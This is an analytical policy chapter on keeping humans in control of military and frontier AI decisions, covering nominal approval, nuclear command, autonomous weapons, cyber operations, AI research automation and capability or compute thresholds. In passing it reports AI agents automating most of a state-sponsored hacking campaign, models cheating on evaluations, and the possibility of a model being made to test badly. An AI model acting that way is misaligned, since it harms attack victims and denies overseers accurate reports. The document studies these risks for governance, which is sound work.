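
### When approval becomes nominal

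An approver can keep her formal role while having no effect on what happens. The clerk in the earlier example, who had seven seconds for each payment, had nearly reached that point. Time pressure can cause this, and so can what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine after seeing it be right many times. The two causes reinforce each other, since someone with no time to check has little choice but to trust the machine.

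In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The launch would not have broken a rule requiring human approval, because a person approved it.

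Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects more mistakes like this. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he warns that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

One response is to guarantee the person time to decide. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, recommends that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. Engineers could build this delay into a weapon, and a court could check whether they had. But five seconds is barely enough to read a description of the target, let alone question it. ARI would also let commanders waive the rule and exempt some kinds of urgent defence. The exemption is understandable, since a missile at twice the speed of sound covers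 more than three kilometres in five seconds, but urgent defence is also where a commander would most want to remove the human.

Even when reviewers have enough time, it is hard to tell real approval from nominal approval. Suppose a system recommends 500 strikes, of which 25 are mistakes. A careful officer rejects 20 of the mistakes, along with 24 sound recommendations that looked doubtful to her, for a total of 44, or about 9%. A tired officer who rejected 44 recommendations more or less at random would stop only about two of the mistakes. Both officers reviewed every strike beforehand and rejected the same number, so an observer would have to know which recommendations were wrong to tell which officer was exercising control.

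### Nuclear launch

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point, so each government has stated it to its own public.

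The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. It does not mention the systems that warn of an attack, suggest a response or transmit the order, and it gives neither side a way to check whether the other is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* separates the authority to command nuclear forces from the means of exercising it, which include communications, equipment, procedures and people. AI could take over much of what these do without changing who holds the authority.

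People in those supporting roles have mattered. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. He had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that required a human only for the launch decision would have allowed a machine to replace him.

American policy already went further than the joint statement. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. If China accepted the same wording, it would have to keep people in its early-warning centres as well as at the top of its chain of command. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* treats the 2024 statement as only a starting point because AI is starting to enter command and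 early-warning systems.

Even so, nuclear launch is the clearest of the four decisions considered here. Everyone understands what a launch is, and nobody has launched a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no routine automated launches to blur the limit. Under the rule, leaders also keep a power that they want anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed handing over nuclear decisions would quickly lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share them. China's command structure reserves the authority to launch for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping.

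The lack of verification matters less when a government believes its rival would keep humans in charge out of self-interest. But that self-interest also means the statement restrains very little, since the two leaders mostly promised to do what they were already going to do.

The argument from self-interest is weakest for a leader who fears that a surprise attack will kill him before he can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system for retaliation. It reportedly settled on one, known as Perimeter, that could detect a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the leadership but left the last step to officers in a bunker. This choice partly supports the claim that governments are reluctant to automate retaliation fully. It also shows a gap in the 2024 wording, because a leader could order a machine in advance to retaliate under certain conditions, then claim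 that a human had controlled the decision.

The time available for a real decision is also getting shorter. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and the president has only the time left after others have detected it and reached him. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that Russia's hypersonic and counterspace weapons have left less time to check an alert and decide than at any point since the Cold War. A president with six minutes to decide would satisfy the 2024 statement by agreeing with an AI system's assessment that an attack is under way.

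### Weapons and "meaningful human control"

Drones and missiles are much harder to cover, because armies use them every day and have automated parts of their operation for decades. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. A ban on attacks without approval would therefore forbid guns that sailors depend on, and an exception for defence would have to define what counts as defence.

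Since about 2013, campaigners have tried to define the right limit with the phrase "meaningful human control". It usually means that a person understands what the weapon will attack and in what circumstances, has the time and information to judge whether the attack is justified, and can stop it. The phrase has been popular partly because it rules out approval in name only. But understanding, time and information all come in degrees, and governments that accept the general idea have defined it very differently.

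The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a low level where that is appropriate. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, China said it would ban systems that are lethal, have no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five properties to be banned, so one with a working off switch would be exempt.

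Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The talks reached a partial result on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

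About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, a call for negotiations had won the backing of 163 states in a General Assembly committee, where no single state can block a vote. Support is broad but, as with the pledge on anti-satellite tests, doesn't include some of the states that matter most.

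The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The second ban would be simpler to state because it would depend on whether a weapon targets people, not on how much human control is meaningful. However, a drone that targets a truck can still kill the driver.

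These weapons are already in use. Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* relays a New York Times account of a Russian drone that hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three civilians. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software on little power. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the area and that its AI then selected the target.

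The chip alone is weak evidence for this. Nvidia didn't design it for weapons, and a drone could use one to navigate or to keep its camera on a target a pilot had picked. The stronger evidence is that the system could reportedly operate without the parts needed for remote piloting. If the drone was out of contact, nobody could have approved or vetoed its final choice.

The operators' instructions to the drone are harder to establish from the wreckage. They might have loaded a picture of that gas station, in which case a human had chosen the target and the software only recognised it. Or they might have told it to attack any large vehicle, or anything that looked like a fuel depot. The investigators' conclusion rules out the first possibility, but if a Russian official asserted it, the claim would be hard to refute without the drone's software. Also, although a missing radio shows that the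 human was absent, a working one doesn't show that anybody was using it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American government argued over this line with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in late February. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said current AI systems were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human.

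The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI in that way, and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the move in court. Until then, the military had found Claude useful. ARI cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon used it in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

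The government's claim that it should decide is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier. But its assurance that it would stay within the law is weaker than it sounds, because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive permits them after a review. Anthropic's line also depends on capability. Amodei objected to weapons that are unreliable now, so a better model could remove his objection.

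The dispute is discouraging for anyone who hopes to negotiate this line between states. The two sides agreed on what the military should do for now, and the government still refused to promise it in a contract. It would probably be at least as reluctant to promise it to Beijing in a treaty with inspections.

### Cyber operations

A cyberattack can happen faster than any drone strike, and the victim may not know who is responsible. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published a pair of proposals for this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson and Jiang take part in unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

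Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim couldn't tell the resulting attack from one that was ordered. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The gap between the Pentagon's directive and China's 2022 paper suggests he is right to worry about this.

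The rule on nuclear command systems is close to a bright line. There are few targets, few people have an ordinary reason to break into them, and both governments would treat an intrusion as extraordinary. "Infrastructure" is a much looser term, since it could include a power station or a small clinic's website.

A rule that a human must start an attack also lets AI carry out much of it. ThreatBeat's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and automated 80% to 90% of the work. By Anthropic's account, people still chose the targets, so a human had started each attack. The campaign might have complied with Sisson's rule even if the targets had been nuclear command systems. A stricter rule could also require human approval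 before the agent enters a system or damages anything, but an attacker who followed it would be slower than a rival who didn't. American strategy is moving in the other direction, with a promise to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks.

Defence raises the same difficulty. Jiang describes a case in which one side's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side takes the response for an attack and retaliates, even though neither government decided to start a conflict. He therefore proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

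Hotlines work only if somebody answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. The caller may also lack useful information. Until OpenAI recognised its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, an American official could truthfully have said only that the government did not know what was behind it.

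### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, but the two now have an official channel for discussing them. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the unofficial talks. In September they agreed to a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said what it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange ideas on testing advanced models and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to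 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he described the agreement in several ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

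These rules differ in scope: the first would cover a ship's automatic guns, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign. Someone has to set the threshold for "major". "Involved" may be the weakest word, since it could describe a person with a veto, or even one who planned the operation a week earlier and was then absent.

VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". That wording is even broader and doesn't mention military decisions. The 2024 nuclear statement was only a sentence long, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is so far known from one official's paraphrase, so a government accused of breaking it could reasonably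 dispute what it had promised.

Experts disagree about how much the dialogue can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo expects something closer to crisis management, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes both outcomes as too ambitious for the next phase. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their officials could make a quick improvement by specifying in writing which of Bessent's versions they meant.

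### AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. People worry that humans would be unable to follow or stop the process, so limits on recursive self-improvement are in effect limits on removing humans from research.

In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute supported him two weeks later and, in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Neither request sets a bright line, since "limit" leaves open how much self-improvement is too much. That vagueness may be sensible in an appeal for immediate pressure, but a rival couldn't hold anyone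 to such a limit.

The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were split over whether red lines were a good idea, although 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, with everyone who accepted out of 182 invited. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

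One objection is that a definition corresponds less closely to the risk as it becomes more precise. "The more concrete your red line", a forecasting researcher said, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Suppose the rule forbids any system that scores above 80% on a certain test of research skill. Everyone can check the score, but a system at 75% might speed up research enormously because it is cheap to run in large numbers, while one at 85% might be too slow to matter. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" stays closer to the danger, but people have to decide what counts. One participant pointed out that even compiler optimisation, in which ordinary software makes a program run faster, might qualify.

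Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one called the prospect "a nightmare". A former company researcher was less critical, describing red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is close to Schelling's reason for preferring simple limits, though the researcher was describing a trade-off more than recommending it.

The sample was small and not random, and only one researcher sorted the answers into themes. The interviews took place a year before Türk's appeal, when AI agents could do much less research. The study is therefore better evidence of which arguments experts find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

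Many participants expected humans to be phased out of the research gradually. AI would first speed up people's work, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run the whole cycle. One professor predicted that at this last stage humans would be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

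On that measure, there was no single day between February and August when humans left the loop. A rule against letting AI lead a quarter of the work would have taken effect sometime in the summer, and Anthropic might have learned of it only from the next set of ratings. The change is probably just as gradual within a project. A researcher who used to check every experiment starts reading a daily summary instead, and later a weekly one. Each step is small and saves time, and none is obviously the one that removes her from the loop.

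A better place for the line might be a single decision within the research, such as starting to train a new leading model. Such training runs are rare, occupy many chips for weeks and can easily wait a day for a signature. A rule that a named person must approve each large training run would resemble the nuclear rule because companies would lose little by following it. But it would share the weaknesses of Daley's scheme for declaring large runs in advance, and the approval could be a formality if AI systems had designed the run and written the summary the person read.

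Participants who disliked red lines often preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI systems are doing. Regular figures like Anthropic's would let a government see the trend without forbidding any level of automation. But a company that rates itself can overstate the share to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, and a foreign government would have no way to tell.

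### What outsiders can see

Like the approval step that the engineer turned off in the earlier example, a human's role in a weapon or a research project may be a single software setting. Outsiders have to infer it from other evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official declaration | The policy a government is willing to defend in public | Whether its forces follow the policy |
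| Military exercise with foreign observers | That the system can work with a person approving | Which setting the army would use in a war |
| Log of decisions | That somebody pressed a button, and when | Whether she understood the choice, and whether the log is complete |
| Wreckage | That a weapon had no way to receive orders | Whether anyone was using the link, if it had one |

Wreckage comes closest to independent evidence because the victim holds it and the attacker can't alter it. But it is available only after an attack, and cyber operations leave no comparable physical evidence. Help Net Security calls for agreed procedures to report and investigate incidents, which could at least stop each side from relying on its own experts.

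Audit records are meant to make the logs more trustworthy. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme for weapons in which an army keeps a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army immediately sends an international body a digital fingerprint of the record, like the one that could help identify copies of a model file. If another country later questions the attack, the army hands over the full record and the body checks that the two match, so the army can't change the record afterwards to show an attentive operator if there wasn't one.

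The fingerprint shows that the record hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate. An army could stage the operator's part or leave some attacks unrecorded. Drone wreckage with no matching record would be suspicious, but the army could deny that the drone was its own. A full record would also reveal what the army's sensors can see and how its commanders choose targets, so the army might refuse to hand one over even if it had complied. A state couldn't prove that a human had ordered a secret cyberattack without admitting to the attack.

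It is also hard to tell from records whether approval was nominal. In the example of the 500 strikes, the careful officer and the tired one would leave almost identical logs. Review times might help tell them apart, but the tired officer can meet a minimum review time by just staring at the screen.

Airport X-ray systems sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. Inspectors could test military systems in the same way, by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the officers reject. This would measure judgement directly, and an army has good reason to run such tests on its own officers. But an army seems very unlikely to let a rival run them, because anyone who can feed convincing false targets into a weapons system has learned how to deceive it.

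## Acts that are dangerous only above some capability level

Even if rivals could detect all of these acts immediately, they wouldn't want to forbid most of them in every case. Students publish the weights of weak models every week, and this harms nobody. Governments worry about the release of a model that could help someone shut down a power grid. A sensible rule would therefore forbid release only above some capability level, and somebody would have to choose that level and test models against it. People proposed limits on acts largely to avoid having to set and test for capability levels.

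This objection is more serious than the earlier ones about acts that come in degrees or have become routine. Negotiators can sometimes answer those objections by choosing a rarer or more sharply defined act, but publishing weights is already sharply defined, and how dangerous it is still depends on the model.

### How much each act depends on capability

One can test how far the objection applies by asking what each act would do if the system were weak, and what harmless activity a total ban would prevent.

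| Act | With a weak system | What a ban at every level would also forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Harmless | Small models for translation or speech recognition |
| Unsupervised internet access | Usually harmless | Simple programs that collect prices or weather reports |
| Unsupervised spending | Depends on the sum | Much automated trading |
| Running copies on machines that nobody assigned to the system | A nuisance, sometimes a serious one | Very little |
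| AI research with no person involved | Harmless | Programs that try out training settings overnight |
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Possibly catastrophic | Nothing that either government says it wants |

Spending is a mixed case. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program wasn't intelligent, but the firm had given it control of a great deal of money. Self-replication is also a mixed case. The Morris worm did its damage without any intelligence, but a weak AI model that copied itself would be much easier to remove than one that could hide and earn money.

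Nuclear launch authority is the clear exception. A weak system might mistake a false alarm for an attack, and although a very capable one might make fewer such mistakes, nobody could test it under the conditions of a real nuclear war, and neither the US nor China could prove to the other that its system was safe. No capability level therefore makes it acceptable to hand over the decision, so Biden and Xi didn't need to set a capability threshold when they promised in 2024 to keep it under human control.

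This case differs because the thing handed over is dangerous in itself, as control over a central bank's reserves would be. When people hand over something ordinary, such as a web connection, the danger depends mostly on what the system can do with it.

### Banning the act at every level

One reply to the objection, and the closest equivalent of "no gas", is to ban the act for all systems, including those too weak for it to be dangerous. Nobody then has to test a system's capabilities, and a developer always knows whether it has complied.

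A total ban on releasing open weights would be very disruptive. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and nearly all of them are far too weak to worry a government. The people who publish and use them would ask for exceptions, perhaps for small models or university research, and each exception would need its own boundary. A ban that exempts harmless models soon turns back into "no release above level L".

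Banning an act at every capability level works better when weak systems have little legitimate reason to do it. Hardly anyone needs an AI model that runs copies of itself on strangers' computers, so banning that at every level would prevent little useful work.

### Measuring the capability

Another reply is to keep the capability level as the trigger and try to measure it, through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place.

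Karnofsky's example of a tripwire, the capability that triggers a commitment, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model with this ability could release it only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. Publishing the weights would break both conditions, so the commitment amounts to a ban on open release for models above the tripwire, while models below it could be released as before.

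The idea appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who expected no dangerous models for decades could support it because they expected it to require little more than some tests until then.

But capability tripwires depend heavily on tests. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would have people with no expertise try to build a real weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that didn't have the model. Developers mostly ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that safeguards apply once tests show a model getting close to the tripwire.

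Anthropic ran into this problem with biology. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was an early set of if-then commitments, including a promise to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. When it replaced the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available before such trials finished.

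The new policy dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't promise to do alone. But it does make some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which is close to a self-enforcing agreement.

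The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise worthless. Anthropic's defence is partly convincing. Doubt about the tests did not stop it from applying stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. But it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and an ambiguous result persuaded few of them. The pledge to pause had a separate weakness in the disadvantage of pausing alone, which even a perfect test would not have removed.

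OpenAI's commitments also depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI has to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

OpenAI has had trouble with ambiguous results too. In early August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. On 18 August it still had only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. A rival government would want to know how strong the evidence must be before a model counts as having crossed the line.

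### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The limit on AI research is even harder to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and hacking abilities. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it speeds up research so much that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promises to halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. A forum post on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

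In May 2026 another post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the threshold would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, AI systems could make about three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop. (Six months at five times the speed is two and a half years, but the argument still holds.) OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold increase in the rate of progress, while Anthropic's is a doubling. Two companies worried about the same danger chose different numbers, which is roughly what Schelling would have predicted for a limit on a continuous scale.

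The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generation" of progress and for having nobody outside the company check the result. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. Adding one would clearly be an improvement, but the post's proposed threshold is less convincing. Developers would halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months, or about 340 working hours. How close GPT-5.6 Sol was to this threshold in June 2026 depends on how cheating attempts are counted. At the post's assumed doubling time of three and a half months, it was nearly a year and a half away if they count as failures, and about a month away if they count as successes.

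### Counting computation

Another reply ties the act to a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate before a training run how many calculations it will need, without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They would prefer to limit capability directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

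Their treaty would regulate the act of training, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control everyone who runs it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
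| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The upper cap of 10^24 FLOP is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats 10^24 as the most cautious of three possible levels and warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily.

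To stop secret training, the draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Someone training on a single hidden cluster of 16 H100s at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but about two years to reach 10^24.

Better training methods would gradually make a fixed cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one trained with 81 times as much computation today. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After a little over four years, the ban would start at 10^22 FLOP, a level at which the draft now lets anyone train without asking. Progress can also come in jumps.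 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft therefore restricts research into better methods as well. Runs that need approval could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the work. The cap in FLOP can't last without these research restrictions, but a ban on activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence is far vaguer than the cap.

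Someone would also have to keep adjusting the cap. Under the draft, the head of a technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change, so the old cap would return if the two disagreed about how much methods had improved.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for using numbers to prevent disputes over wording. But that limit led to years of dispute over how to measure the size of the tests. Inspectors who could read the training code before a run began would have a much easier job than the seismologists who estimated the size of nuclear tests, though hidden runs would still be a problem.

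### Ten models under different rules

An invented example shows the error in each reply. Ten developers want to publish their models' weights. Each model has a true danger level from 0 to 100, which nobody can observe, and is dangerous at 60 or above. Regulators can see only a test score, which is a few points off the true level, and the amount of computation used in training.

| Model | True danger | Test score | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
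|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 18 | 0.5 |
| B | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 12 |
| D | 45 | 43 | 4 |
| E | 52 | 61 | 8 |
| F | 57 | 54 | 14 |
| G | 62 | 55 | 6 |
| H | 66 | 69 | 20 |
| I | 78 | 74 | 9 |
| J | 90 | 92 | 50 |

Models A to F are harmless and G to J are dangerous. In the rows marked "a year later", developers can train the same ten models with a third of the computation.

| Rule | Harmless models banned | Dangerous models missed |
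|---|---|---|
| Ban every release | 6 | 0 |
| Ban test scores of 60 or more | 1 (E) | 1 (G) |
| Ban test scores of 50 or more | 2 (E, F) | 0 |
| Ban training compute above 10^25 FLOP | 2 (C, F) | 2 (G, I) |
| The same cap a year later | 0 | 3 (G, H, I) |
| Ban training compute above 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 (C, E, F) | 0 |
| The same cap a year later | 0 | 2 (G, I) |

The test with a buffer, which bans scores of 50 or more, does best here. But it catches every dangerous model only because no score in the example is more than seven points too low, and a real regulator wouldn't know how large the errors were. If model G had scored 49, the test would have missed it. Rivals could also dispute whether G's actual score of 55 was an honest error or whether its developer had arranged for it to do badly.

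The total ban blocks five more harmless models than the test at 60 does, and stops one more dangerous one. The ban is the better choice if releasing one dangerous model would be worse than blocking five harmless ones, which is easy to believe of a model that could help start a pandemic. Outside the example, though, there are many thousands of harmless models for each dangerous one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination. In the example, regulators could test only the seven models above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, ban those that scored 50 or more, and get the same result as from testing all ten. But a year later, models G and I would fall below the filter and go untested, so the filter also has to come down as methods improve.

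Using a single number for the danger level is also a simplification. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that tests can show that an ability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. That depends on who uses the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model that could break into most hospitals' computer systems this year might be nearly harmless once the hospitals had repaired their software. Level L would therefore have to change as defences change, as well as when models do.

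### Limits based on breakout time

In 2026, some people who want to pause AI development proposed setting the limit by breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to get from what an agreement permits to something dangerous. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited centrifuges and uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. For AI, the suggested minimum is two to three years.

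This approach is attractive because it starts from what the monitors need. Suppose inspectors take six months to discover cheating and governments take another six to respond. A limit is then too loose if a cheat could build a dangerous system within eight months of breaking it, even if everything the limit permits is harmless.

The hard part is calculating how long a cheat would need. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train. A cheat with 10,000 hidden H100s, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need about ten months. If training methods became three times as efficient, that would fall to a little over three months. If the dangerous model actually needed only 10^25 FLOP, it would take one month with today's methods. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires. Unlike enriched uranium,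 a permitted model might also help with the research needed to build a forbidden one.

With only 1,000 hidden chips, the original run would take eight years. Limiting the number of hidden chips is therefore the most reliable way to lengthen breakout time, and inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft may leave breakout time too short because it lets countries keep their existing chips. They think dismantling the chips and the supply chain could extend it to a decade or more.

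A limit that kept breakout time constant would also have to get stricter whenever methods improved. A company that had obeyed the rules might then have to delete a model, and nobody could be sure it hadn't kept a copy. Two governments that privately estimated breakout time would probably get very different answers. Breakout time is therefore more useful to negotiators for choosing where to put a cap than as the line itself.

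### What the act still adds

Most rules need a capability level, but they should also name an act, mainly to fix when testing happens. A model's abilities can emerge during training, or months later when a user finds a better way to prompt it, so a capability threshold alone doesn't establish when to test. If the rule names an act, such as uploading the weights or giving the model a password to somebody's bank account, the developer can test the model before doing it.

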